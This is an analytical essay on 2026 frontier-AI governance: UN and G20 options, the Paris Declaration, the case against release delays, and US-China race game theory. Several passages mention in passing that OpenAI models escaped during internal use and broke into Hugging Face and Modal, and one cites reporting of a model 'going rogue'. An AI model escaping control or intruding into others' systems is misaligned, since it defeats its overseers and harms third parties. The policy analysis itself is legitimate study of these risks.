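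Only the Security Council can order countries to do something, and any of its five permanent members, including the United States and China, can veto the order. A slowdown ordered by the Council would therefore need both countries to agree, and if they agreed, they would have little need for the order. By supplying neutral staff, common definitions and a place to take complaints, an international body could still help them keep such an agreement, but it couldn't replace it.

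The United States and China could also cripple an AI agency by paying their dues late, because testing frontier models is expensive. If the agency divided its costs as the UN divides its regular budget, the United States would owe 22% and China about 20%. AI companies could pay instead, but the agency would then depend on the companies it oversees, which is the problem critics see in FINRA.

A large state can also leave an international body easily. The United States completed its withdrawal from the World Health Organization in January 2026, and Trump ordered it out of the IPCC the same month.

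### What governments and companies have proposed

Campaigners were already asking for more than the current proposals in September 2025, when the Global Call for AI Red Lines urged governments to agree on things AI must never do. It also called for checks that outsiders can audit and an independent body to oversee the agreement, according to Gizmodo's *AI experts urgently call on governments to think about maybe doing something*. It left the details, including the prohibitions themselves, to governments.

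The companies' chief executives made their own appeals to governments at the G7 summit in Evian, France, on June 17, 2026. Hassabis said the world needed a "U.S.-led standards body" that would ideally cooperate closely with other democracies. Amodei urged governments to "resist the temptation to splinter" into different national rules, and Altman warned them against leaving their responsibilities to companies like his.

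Brookings calls this offer obviously self-serving, since one set of rules is cheaper for the companies than many, but would accept it if governments and civil society helped write the standards and somebody enforced them. Brookings also wants the standards to cover competition, for example whether small developers get fair access to computing power. This aim is reasonable, but it would give the body a second large and contentious job before it had shown it could do the first.

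Three months later a group of governments went further than the companies had. Jonas Gahr Støre, Norway's prime minister, and Alexander Stubb, Finland's president, drafted a two-page appeal and recruited other leaders by text message. Mark Carney of Canada replied within ten minutes, according to Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson (2026), in *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls*, a Wall Street Journal report. The text, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), appeared on September 21 and has three requests:

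1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and enough access for independent evaluators.
2. Governments should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region can get expertise and trusted evaluations.
3. UN members should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

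Press reports differ on how many countries signed. The published list has 22 names. Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission, and the other 21 signatories represent 20 countries because two of them are Finnish. *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) also gives 20. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives 21 countries plus the Commission, perhaps because it counts Finland twice.

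The list extends beyond rich Western democracies such as Germany, Spain and Australia to include Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. But Stanciuc points out that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were missing. The signatories therefore host very little of the frontier development they want to control.

States would only "explore" an institution, and it would have no power to test a model itself, block a release or order a slowdown. In their first request, the signatories ask companies to adopt mandatory tests, but only governments can make a test mandatory, and the signatories do not promise to do so in their own countries.

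### The Security Council and the Paris Declaration

France used its presidency of the Security Council to convene a meeting on 23 September. It was the Council's first about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*. The Center on International Cooperation, a research institute at New York University, reports that 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly that week mentioned AI, whereas only five delegations had raised it four years earlier.

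Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, was one of four guests who briefed the Council. He told members that they faced a threat "that none can contain alone", as quoted in Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). He criticized companies that say competition forces them to race: "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can." He also wanted a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report one.

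Altman also asked for shared standards and a fast system for classifying incidents. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Amodei proposed cooperation at three levels of difficulty. Every country could support a narrow ban, such as one on using AI to develop biological weapons. States would also need ways to assess frontier models and verify each other's commitments. There should be common testing standards and a duty to report incidents that affect global security.

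Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, by contrast, thought the biggest danger was that only a few companies and countries would have powerful AI. He suggested making companies share full records of what their agents do, and wanted more open-source AI. An oversight body that restricted open weights would worsen the danger he was most worried about, so although the guests agreed about reporting incidents, they agreed much less about what should follow.

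The governments disagreed more. France's foreign minister, who chaired the meeting, wanted common rules and a global mechanism under the UN. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, answered that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026) reports that he also denied that rapid progress was a reason to pause. Russia's representative accepted that humans must control AI but wanted each state to decide on its own controls. The representative also wanted any talks to be between governments, which would exclude the companies, and to proceed by consensus, which would let Russia block anything it disliked.

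Donald Trump had already dismissed international AI oversight as a "globalist scheme" (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*) and wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, noted that even Xi Jinping took a different position.

Emmanuel Macron tried again on November 9 with a declaration that companies could sign as well as states. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the first signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, but that Google and Meta did not sign. The US and China did not sign either, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussion by video.

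Two governments have published different lists of signatories. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states and ten companies. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits the Japanese company Sakana AI. The coalition gained three important members in France, Japan and the United Kingdom, none of which had signed the September call. Germany, which signed in September, is on neither list.

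The Dutch and Canadian versions also differ on verification. In the Dutch text, the signatories call for urgent results in transparency, incident reporting, risk management "and verification". The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) has the same wording, but the Canadian version leaves verification out, which may be a clerical mistake from a draft that changed late. The practical difference is small for now, because nothing in the rest of the text explains how anyone would verify anything.

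The commitments are more specific than September's. Governments, researchers and developers promise to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format, and share incident reports and early warnings. Governments also promise confidential channels for whistleblowers, and developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks.

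The developers' most useful promise is to have mechanisms for shutting down a model "including during training and internal use", which covers the stage at which OpenAI's prototype escaped. A coordinated pause would also require companies to be able to stop their own training runs reliably.

Other promises have broad exceptions. Developers will support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in line with existing practices, so a company that admits no evaluators today could argue that it already complies. The declaration sets no penalties and no shared limits on risk, and the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) complained that it was too weak. The signatories also dropped the idea of a new institution. They mention the September call approvingly, but agree only to explore whether "a cooperation mechanism would help" with reporting incidents.

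### A small club or everyone?

In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, suggested a World AI Cooperation Organisation, probably based in Shanghai. Chinese officials described aims that were mostly about spreading the benefits of AI to developing countries and aligning national rules and technical standards. They did not include inspecting data centres or blocking models. After a meeting in June 2026, China again called for a global organisation open to all countries rather than one led by the United States, according to ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action*. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reports that China is also not opposed to oversight within the UN.

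Hassabis and Altman want the United States to lead instead, with other democracies joining first. The usual argument for starting with a smaller group is that it can agree on standards faster. Suppose each government has a 95% chance of accepting a proposed standard and decides independently. If all of them must agree, a group of seven would adopt the standard about 70% of the time, a group of forty about 13% of the time, and all 193 UN members almost never.

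That calculation applies to unanimous decisions, though, and a large organisation doesn't have to require unanimity. ICAO adopts standards for 193 countries by a vote of its Council. Large groups can also move fast when the subject is narrow and the need is obvious. Five months after the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, governments adopted a treaty on early notice of nuclear accidents, and the Soviet Union signed it. An agreement to report AI incidents looks much more like that treaty than like a limit on training.

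Secrecy is a better argument for the club, which can share more because it can choose and expel its members. Evaluators who find out how a model attacks a power grid learn how to attack one themselves, and few governments would share that knowledge with nearly two hundred others. Data Center Knowledge's *Global adversaries and allies reach first agreement on containing AI risks* reports that some delegates objected to China's presence even at Britain's AI summit in November 2023, which produced only a general statement.

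Supporters of a universal body have the stronger case on legitimacy. Countries that had no part in writing the rules have less reason to follow them, particularly if the countries that wrote them also have the leading companies. ITPro asks why foreign developers would submit to American approval, and Hassabis's plan offers them only one incentive, access to the American market. Many governments outside the G7 worry that they won't get the technology at all. The September call promised to strengthen oversight without widening the gap in access, which may help explain why Kenya and South Africa signed.

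Chinese participation matters most for open-weight models, because Chinese developers publish the best of them. A club without China could ban the sale of a dangerous Chinese model, but it couldn't stop people from downloading it. China is far more likely to join a body it helped found than one that certifies countries by American criteria. But its stated support for a UN framework is weak evidence that it would accept intrusive checks, because it won't have to follow through as long as the United States is certain to refuse.

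A club can also admit its rivals later. FATF began with the G7 and a few other countries, and China joined in 2007. The G7 founded the Financial Stability Forum in 1999 to watch for dangers to the financial system. After the 2008 crisis, the G20 turned it into the Financial Stability Board and brought in China and other large emerging economies. The board has no legal powers, but its members review each other's compliance and include nearly every country whose banks could cause a global crisis. Carney, who chaired the board for seven years, now proposes a global "technology stability" body to help set norms and constraints for AI, and the name suggests he has the same model in mind.

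This seems a more promising start than either an American club or a UN agency. It would include both the United States and China without giving Russia a veto, and it would not need a treaty. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming G20 presidency, and the G20 would be a natural place to set up such a body. Sensitive test results could stay within a smaller group of trusted institutes, while every country could join the ban on biological weapons and the system for reporting incidents.

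All of these designs depend more on US participation than on any particular form of membership, and the Trump administration has rejected the whole idea. Members of the club it offers instead would trade and invest together, but would not hold back any models. At a summit in Washington on June 25, the State Department's Jacob Helberg invited free-market economies to cooperate on AI and told them not to approach it "primarily through the lens of restriction", according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026).

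Støre, Carney and Macron are therefore starting without either of the two leading AI powers. They can draw on large markets, the European Union's AI law and, in Britain, one of the most experienced government testing institutes. They also have written promises from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose own government made none. They could agree on how to test models and report accidents, and refuse to admit models that fail the tests. For now, refusing them would mean giving up some of the best models without stopping the companies that built them.

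## The case against delaying releases

Opponents of delay think the other camps pay too little attention to what people lose while they wait for a model. They argue that a government that rejects the best models denies patients, scientists and businesses whatever benefits those models could have brought. The opponents include advisers to Donald Trump, companies that publish or host open-weight models, and academics who doubt that AI research is about to accelerate as the signatories of the July staff letter fear.

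### What the opponents want instead

David Sacks has probably had the most influence. He is a venture capitalist who ran AI and cryptocurrency policy at the White House until March 2026 and now co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. On May 21, Trump called off the signing of an executive order on AI a few hours before it was due, because he worried that the order could weaken America's lead, according to PBS's *Trump explains why he postponed signing AI executive order* (2026). Sacks, Elon Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had all phoned him, according to Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026). The order that Trump signed in June set voluntary terms that gave the government up to 30 days with a model before release. The Standard's *As Trump cheerleads for AI some in MAGA world fret* reports that an earlier draft specified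 90 days.

Sacks mainly objects to making companies ask permission. In July he wrote that "permissionless innovation" had won America the internet, and that it could win AI too if the government dealt with risks "in a targeted way", according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). A month later he called a federal regulator "a DMV for AI", after the state offices that license American drivers, which are notorious for their queues. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, reports that Sacks expected models to wait in line for approval while China's developers carried on. By September he thought the debate was "becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

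Sacks doesn't object to a company slowing itself down, and in September he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to do so. But according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), he rejected an antitrust waiver "so you can form a cartel" and any approval process that would replace product liability, the law that makes companies pay for harm their products cause. He thinks liability and market pressure already discipline developers.

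The European Union is strengthening its liability law. Constantin reports that from December 9 it will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability, so an injured person will not have to prove that the developer was careless. But the EU also regulates AI models directly, so it evidently does not think liability is enough.

Liability works well when a company can afford to pay for the harm it causes, but badly for a catastrophe. If an accident did $10 trillion of damage, selling all of Anthropic at its May valuation of $965 billion would cover less than a tenth of it. Approval and liability can also coexist. In 2009 the US Supreme Court held that federal approval of a drug's label did not stop an injured patient from suing the manufacturer. Congress could write the same rule for AI.

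### What would a year's delay cost?

If a delayed model would have helped researchers find a cancer treatment sooner, some patients will die because of the delay. Nobody can name these patients, so they attract less attention than the victims of an accident. Drug regulators have long faced this difficulty, and they get more recognition for blocking a harmful drug than for approving a good one a year early. Frances Kelsey of the Food and Drug Administration became famous for holding up thalidomide in the early 1960s, before doctors learned that it had harmed thousands of babies in other countries.

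The Heritage Foundation's *Sam Altman & Jensen Huang Visit Washington, D.C. at Our AI Moment* warns that a bureaucratic "safety" mindset could imperil "tens of trillions in long-term gains". A delay would postpone most of these gains rather than cancel them. Nobody knows their true value, but as an illustration, if they were worth $25 trillion and people valued a benefit 4% less for each year they had to wait, a one-year delay would cost about $1 trillion. The added safety would have to be worth at least that much to justify the delay.

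The other side of the calculation requires an estimate of the loss from a catastrophe. Semafor's *Trump eyes more AI restrictions following OpenAI's model going rogue* describes an MIT survey of 272 experts that defined a catastrophe as 1 million deaths, $100 billion in losses or "civilization-scale" harm. Deaths can be compared with money by valuing each life at $10 million, somewhat less than American agencies usually assume when they assess safety rules.

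Let D be the loss from the delay and L the loss from the catastrophe. The delay breaks even when it lowers the probability of the catastrophe by D ÷ L. In the last column of the table, D also includes a million deaths, assuming the delayed models would have prevented a tenth of one year's cancer deaths worldwide.

| Catastrophe | Loss (L) | Reduction needed if delay costs $1 trillion | Reduction needed if delay costs $11 trillion |
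|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion of damage | $0.1 trillion | No reduction is enough | No reduction is enough |
| 1 million deaths | $10 trillion | 10 percentage points | No reduction is enough |
| 100 million deaths | $1,000 trillion | 0.1 points | 1.1 points |
| Human extinction (8 billion deaths) | $80,000 trillion | 1 chance in 80,000 | About 1 chance in 7,300 |

Whether a delay is worthwhile depends mostly on how bad a catastrophe it might prevent. A year's delay would not be worth it to avoid a $100 billion disaster, even if that disaster were otherwise certain. Someone who takes the risk of extinction seriously would accept the delay for a tiny reduction in that risk, even at the higher cost estimate. So Sacks and the supporters of a halt could agree on every economic figure and still disagree about delay.

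The experts in the MIT survey gave 18 of 24 kinds of risk more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe before 2030. To calculate whether delay is justified, we also need to know how much it would reduce the risk. If a year of extra work removed a fifth of a 10% risk, the risk would fall by 2 percentage points. That is far too little to justify a year's delay if the catastrophe would kill a million people, but enough at either cost if it would kill a hundred million. Some opponents think delay would increase the risk by helping China or by denying new models to defenders, in which case preventing a catastrophe could not justify delay, however many people it would kill.

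Most testing proposals involve much shorter delays. If companies keep training during testing, a 30-day review makes every model a month late, but the delays do not accumulate. The review then does about a twelfth as much harm as a one-year delay, so to justify it, the probability of the million-death catastrophe would have to fall by about 0.8 percentage points instead of 10.

Supporters of slowing down mostly accept that AI could do a great deal of good. Amodei wrote in August that the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including his own, is that they have not yet delivered on their big promises. Supporters can also point out that people would keep the models they already have, and that the benefits could still arrive after a delay but not after human extinction. But a late benefit doesn't help someone who dies waiting for it, so the calculation should include the lives in the last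 column.

### Is AI research about to speed up?

Much of the fear of catastrophe comes from the idea of recursive self-improvement, and several academics think the companies have not made a case for it. Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that the increase in AI-written code is a sign of a helpful technology rather than "a great leap". In the same article, Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, said the big companies have joined a "hype train".

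Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, argues in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm* that larger language models alone will not produce superintelligence. He thinks the companies avoid this problem by claiming that the models will work out the missing pieces themselves, which he calls a "warmed-over version" of an idea from the 1960s. The companies' claim looks circular if the missing piece is the ability to do original research, but less so if most AI research consists of scaling things up and fixing what breaks, as Favaro and Clark say.

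Sinha (2026) argues in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?* that panic about rogue minds and utopian hype both rest on misleading metaphors. This criticism also applies to some opponents of delay. Trump told the UN in September that he now preferred to call the technology "super intelligence" and that whoever wins the race to it "wins". It is hard to dismiss superintelligence as fantasy while also insisting that America must reach it first.

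The sceptics' best evidence comes from Google, a leading developer, whose safety report on its Gemini 4 Argon model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research. AI was automating some parts of the work, but people remained involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) reports that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Google attributed Argon's unusually high score on its internal capability index to more computing power and organisational investment.

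A month later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to say the opposite. In a Financial Times interview published on November 29, he said recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the quality of Google's Gemini 4 models and the speed of their release (Faisal, 2026, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*). The company released four of them between October 13 and November 18. AI had helped design the models, generate training data and find bugs, though Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process ran without people.

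The two accounts use partly different definitions. Google's report was about the speed of the whole research process, whereas Kavukcuoglu counted any AI help in building the next model. If AI makes programming ten times faster and programming is 30% of the work, the whole project goes only about 1.4 times as fast. If AI did the same for 90% of the work, the project would go more than five times as fast. Both sides should therefore expect modest gains while people still do much of the research, and the October finding is little evidence of what happens once they no longer do.

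The definitions don't fully explain the difference between the two accounts, because Google's report credited Argon's score to compute and investment, while Kavukcuoglu emphasised self-improvement in an interview. The report is better evidence than an interview remark, but Google had reason to reassure regulators, and Kavukcuoglu had reason to impress customers.

There is also some direct evidence of what AI cannot yet do. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes experiments in which AI agents tried to carry out open-ended AI research and write it up. Expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected" the papers. Kapoor and colleagues see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers, which has improved rapidly, and its performance on messier tasks, which has not kept up. Humans had already written the scoring rules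 for the problem on which Anthropic's agents did so well in April.

But a lot of AI research is easy to check. A developer can measure whether training code runs faster or a model costs less to serve. Willison (2026) mentions in *Open letters about AI development* that OpenAI used its Sol model to cut its serving costs by 20%. If such gains are enough, AI may speed up progress before it can write a good paper. Kapoor and colleagues take this possibility seriously and plan to repeat their experiments with newer models to get early warnings.

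Doubts about recursive self-improvement are a good reason to question a speed limit on AI research, but they hardly weaken the case for testing whether a model can attack a power grid or help somebody make a virus. A model could do either without improving itself.

### Institutions and resilience

Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly and eventually to transform society, but they think the speed of that transformation depends more on how fast people and organisations change than on how capable the models are. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, made an earlier version of the argument and compared AI to electricity and the internet. American factories did not get half of their mechanical power from electric motors until about forty years after the first public power stations opened, partly because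 owners had to redesign the buildings to benefit.

In medicine, too, an AI system might suggest a promising drug in an afternoon, but clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues would therefore put more effort into making trials faster. This is an argument against treating slower AI as the main answer, but it also weakens the argument that delay forgoes benefits, so a critic of delay cannot rely fully on both. If a drug would have waited two years for a trial anyway, discovering it a month later may do patients little or no harm.

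The same view leads Kapoor and colleagues to favour resilience, which they call the most neglected defence against AI risks. Resilience means making society harder to damage, whatever models people have. Hospitals can keep working backups, software makers can fix flaws faster, and laboratories that sell DNA can check what their customers order. These measures would help against Chinese, stolen or open-weight models, which an American release rule does not reliably control. They would also help if the developer's tests missed something.

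One strong argument against delay is that governments have never kept a widely useful digital technology scarce for long, so it may be better to spend money on protection that works after the technology spreads. Much of that protection is worth having even if the fears about AI turn out to be wrong, because hospitals also need protection from ordinary criminals.

This argument is weaker for attacks, which slow institutions delay much less than useful applications. A hospital may need years to adopt an AI system, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without needing any institution's approval. A pathogen's spread would not depend on organisations adapting either. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens suspects that people like the "normal technology" view mainly because they want it to be true, and wants faster work on governance and alignment.

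Resilience also takes time to build, and Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing the pace of change can provide valuable time. They object to preserving the status quo as a goal in itself, and give as an example resistance to self-driving cars, which they consider safer than human drivers. Their position is therefore compatible with a short delay that governments use to strengthen defences, but much less compatible with a halt that lasts until experts agree on how to control superintelligence.

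### Open weights

Open-model developers oppose release rules for a different reason. They think exclusive control of powerful AI by a few companies is itself dangerous. Sacks agrees, and wrote in August that Amodei considers frontier AI "too powerful to distribute", while Sacks and his allies consider it "too powerful to centralize". On July 28, the day the staff letter appeared, Zuckerberg presented broad access to "personal superintelligence" as a safeguard against control by a handful of companies and governments, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026).

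Four days earlier, a group of technology companies had published an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). More than 270 companies and organisations had signed it by August 3, including Nvidia, Amazon, Meta, Google and OpenAI. The signatories also included Hugging Face and Modal, the two companies that OpenAI's escaped models had broken into earlier that month.

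The signatories argue that open weights let start-ups, universities and public bodies use advanced AI without paying frontier prices or depending on one supplier, and that the resulting competition lowers costs and spreads the gains. They also argue that open weights improve security because many researchers can examine a model and help to repair it, as programmers do with open-source software. They say a closed model can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect.

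They admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer cannot recall them and modified copies are hard to trace. But they argue that attackers will have advanced AI anyway, so defenders need comparable models. They ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" and to leave room for distillation (training one model on another's outputs).

Amodei replied three days later, in Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models*. He denied that Anthropic had ever wanted to ban open-weights models, and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He wrote that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would protect Anthropic from competition but would not stop criminals. He supported requiring every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to pass the same safety tests, and cracking down on industrial-scale distillation.

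Amodei disagrees with the signatories about who benefits from wide access. He fears that a capable model could quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon using easily available materials, while a defence would take years to organise even in the best case. The comparison with open-source software is weak in biology because a programmer can publish a fix for a software flaw within hours, but vaccinating eight billion people takes much longer.

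Both sides have commercial reasons for their views. The White House has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3, and The Next Web points out that this gives Anthropic a more direct commercial grievance than any other company in the dispute. Nvidia, meanwhile, sells chips to people who run open models, and Microsoft and Amazon rent them computers.

Amodei's proposal to test open and closed models alike may put open models at a disadvantage. Suppose two models are equally able to help somebody make a pathogen. The closed model's developer can pass the test by blocking such requests on its own servers. The open model's developer can train it to refuse them, but users can remove that training, and a careful tester would have to assume that they will. The same rule could then allow the closed model and ban the open one, even if nobody intended a ban. Amodei thinks tests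 should settle whether open models are riskier, and he mentions research on "modular training strategies" that might make open models safer.

Approving an open-weight model is also a one-time decision. A regulator can approve a closed model for six months and then reconsider, but its decision on an open model has to be right for every later use and modification.

Amodei concedes that testing would work only if it were global and included even the Chinese Communist Party. Otherwise, a rule that keeps a capability off the American market delays access to it only until open-weight developers elsewhere match it.

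Release rules could still help. A delay of a few months could be enough to fix the worst software flaws, and most people will never run a frontier model on their own hardware. But opponents are right that a rule covering only closed American models would burden the developers that are easiest to supervise.

### The money at stake

Investors have put enormous sums into data centres because they expect models to keep improving and customers to pay for them. The Heritage Foundation cites estimates that AI data centres account for nearly three-quarters of current American economic growth, and says that a policy change could endanger trillions of dollars in near-term investment.

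Investors saw what delay might look like when the government intervened in June. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology said, "This is how you crash the U.S. AI market", according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). Paul Kedrosky, a venture capitalist, called the restrictions "hugely bearish", because investors would value AI companies less if the government could hold back their best products.

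The financial harm from a delay seems to depend heavily on its length. If investors want a return of 12% a year, delaying all of a company's future profits by one month lowers its value by about 1%, and delaying them by a year lowers it by about 11%. For a company worth $965 billion, those losses are about $9 billion and $103 billion. A predictable 30-day review would therefore be a minor problem, but a year-long pause would do serious damage, particularly to companies that have borrowed to buy chips that soon become outdated.

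The harm is greater when the delay affects one company and not its rivals. AI companies keep overtaking one another, so a new model may have only a few months in the lead, when it can earn the most revenue. A rule that delays every company equally costs each of them much less. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, told Axios that he supports clear regulation, but that "it's hard to build when there's a moving target". He is objecting to unpredictable orders, which supporters of a testing law want to replace with known deadlines.

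Anthropic's annual revenue rate rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion by mid-August, according to Bloomberg figures that Kahn cites, even though its two newest models were suspended in June. This is slight evidence that a short delay need not make sales collapse, but one company's brief suspension doesn't show much about the effects of a long pause. Kahn also argues that regulated industries can thrive, and notes that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules.

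The growth figure counts construction spending whether or not the finished data centre is ever useful. If that spending stopped, some of the workers and money would move to other projects. The lasting loss would be the useful work the data centres would have done, which the cost of delay already includes. A sudden stop could still cause a recession, which is a good argument for announcing any slowdown well in advance.

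An economy that depends this heavily on better models is also vulnerable to a technical stall, which would disappoint investors just as a regulator's delay would. If investment keeps growing, a pause in 2028 will cost more than one in 2027 and face more powerful opponents. People who expect to need a pause eventually therefore have a reason to agree on the terms soon.

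## Would a slowdown hand the lead to China?

Opponents of a slowdown often argue that no country will slow down alone, because doing so would give its rivals a commercial and military advantage. This argument holds only if a rival is close enough to overtake the leader, the rival keeps going when the leader slows, and the lost advantage outweighs any safety gained from the delay.

The argument also applies to some proposals much more than others. A 30-day test before release hardly affects an American company's technical lead, because training and internal use continue. The delay may even protect that lead slightly, because foreign companies can't copy the outputs of a model they can't use. A pause in training, however, would give competitors time to catch up.

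American officials tend to describe their country's lead over China as large and valuable. Trump said in May that the United States was ahead "by a lot", in an interview reproduced in Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But if the lead is as large as Trump says, the United States can pause for some months without losing it.

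### Two versions of the race

Whether a country should race depends on what it expects its rival to do, which is the kind of problem game theory studies. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, supposes that each country values survival at 1 and strategic control of AI at 4. If both countries pause or both race, they share control equally. If only one races, it gets full control.

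In this example, the chance of a catastrophe is 10% if both countries pause, 20% if one races and 40% if both race. Racing lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2. If both pause, each country gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5, while a country that races alone gets 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2.

The third column of the table gives Gan's results, with the American payoff first. The last column gives the results if the chance of catastrophe when only one country races is 40% instead of 20%, with his other assumptions unchanged.

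| United States | China | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses | Pauses | 2.5, 2.5 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| Races | Pauses | 3.2, 0.6 | 2.2, 0.4 |
| Pauses | Races | 0.6, 3.2 | 0.4, 2.2 |
| Races | Races | 1.0, 1.0 | 1.0, 1.0 |

With Gan's numbers, each country does better by racing, both when the other slows down (3.2 rather than 2.5) and when the other races (1.0 rather than 0.6). Both therefore race and get 1.0, although each would get 2.5 if both slowed down. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the objection to slowing down is correct unless something changes the payoffs.

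In the assurance game, each country prefers to pause if the other does, because winning a race that is likely to end in catastrophe isn't worth much. It still prefers to race if the other races. A country should pause if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will. The objection that nobody should pause alone is then correct, but it doesn't follow that nobody will pause.

One game turns into the other when the danger from a lone racer passes 34%. With Gan's original risks, if each country valued control at less than 2 instead of 4, it would do best to pause whatever its rival did. Gan says no evidence guides the values he assigns to survival and control, so these thresholds only illustrate what the disagreement is about.

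Two countries can end up racing in either a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game, so the race itself doesn't show which one the US and China are in. Trump told the same interviewer in May that guardrails were hard to agree on while "we are competing with each other", which is consistent with both. Better evidence would be how a government behaves when it is fairly sure that the other is holding back. In a prisoner's dilemma, it would take advantage, and would want to inspect its rival while hiding its own work. In an assurance game, it would benefit from proving that it had stopped, so an unprompted offer to open its own data centres would be a strong sign of that game.

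The United States and China may also differ in what they stand to gain or lose from a slowdown. During the Cold War, for example, Richard Nixon gave up America's offensive biological weapons in 1969 without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 ban on these weapons but secretly expanded its programme.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) cites a March 2026 comparison by Stanford University in which the top American model scored 2.7% higher than the top Chinese one on Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. If the leading model scores about 1,500, the gap is about 40 points, and voters would prefer the American answer about 56% of the time.

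This gap looks tiny, but Arena voters mostly don't ask models to find security flaws or run a week of experiments. The figure is also older than Mythos and Moonshot's Kimi K3, the Chinese model that worried investors in July. Estimates in months are more useful. Hassabis said in January that leading Chinese models were "only a matter of months behind", Scher and colleagues estimated about six months in 2025, and Gan considers a range of four to eight. Outsiders can compare only released models, so nobody can say with much confidence how far apart the laboratories' internal models are.

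Private investment in AI is about 23 times as high in the United States as in China, but American companies released 50 notable models in 2025, compared with 30 from China. Chips, copying and open publication help explain why the gap in models is so much smaller than the gap in investment.

**Chips.** The US government lets China buy Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, under licence. According to the Fudan researchers, the Commerce Department had approved around ten Chinese companies by May, each for up to 75,000 chips. If each bought its full allowance, they would have about 750,000 chips. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so that would be enough for seven or eight of the 100,000-chip data centres discussed earlier.

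But Nvidia had not delivered any by then. The chips would have to pass through the United States for testing, where Chinese officials fear somebody could tamper with them. The US government also takes a share of the revenue. Chinese chips already made up more than 41% of shipments in China in 2025. In November Bessent reported "a paucity of orders" for the H200 and thought China's own chips were probably many years behind.

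**Smuggling and renting.** Chinese developers can also get computing power that American rules are meant to deny them. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Renting is easier to do openly, because a company in China can use chips in a foreign data centre over the internet. On November 16 the Commerce Department took steps to restrict such rentals.

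**Copying.** A White House memorandum issued before the May summit accused foreign organisations, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models, which means training their own models on the American models' outputs. Distillation lets a follower learn what the leader found out, at a much lower cost. It is much less useful for overtaking the leader, because it needs a better model to copy.

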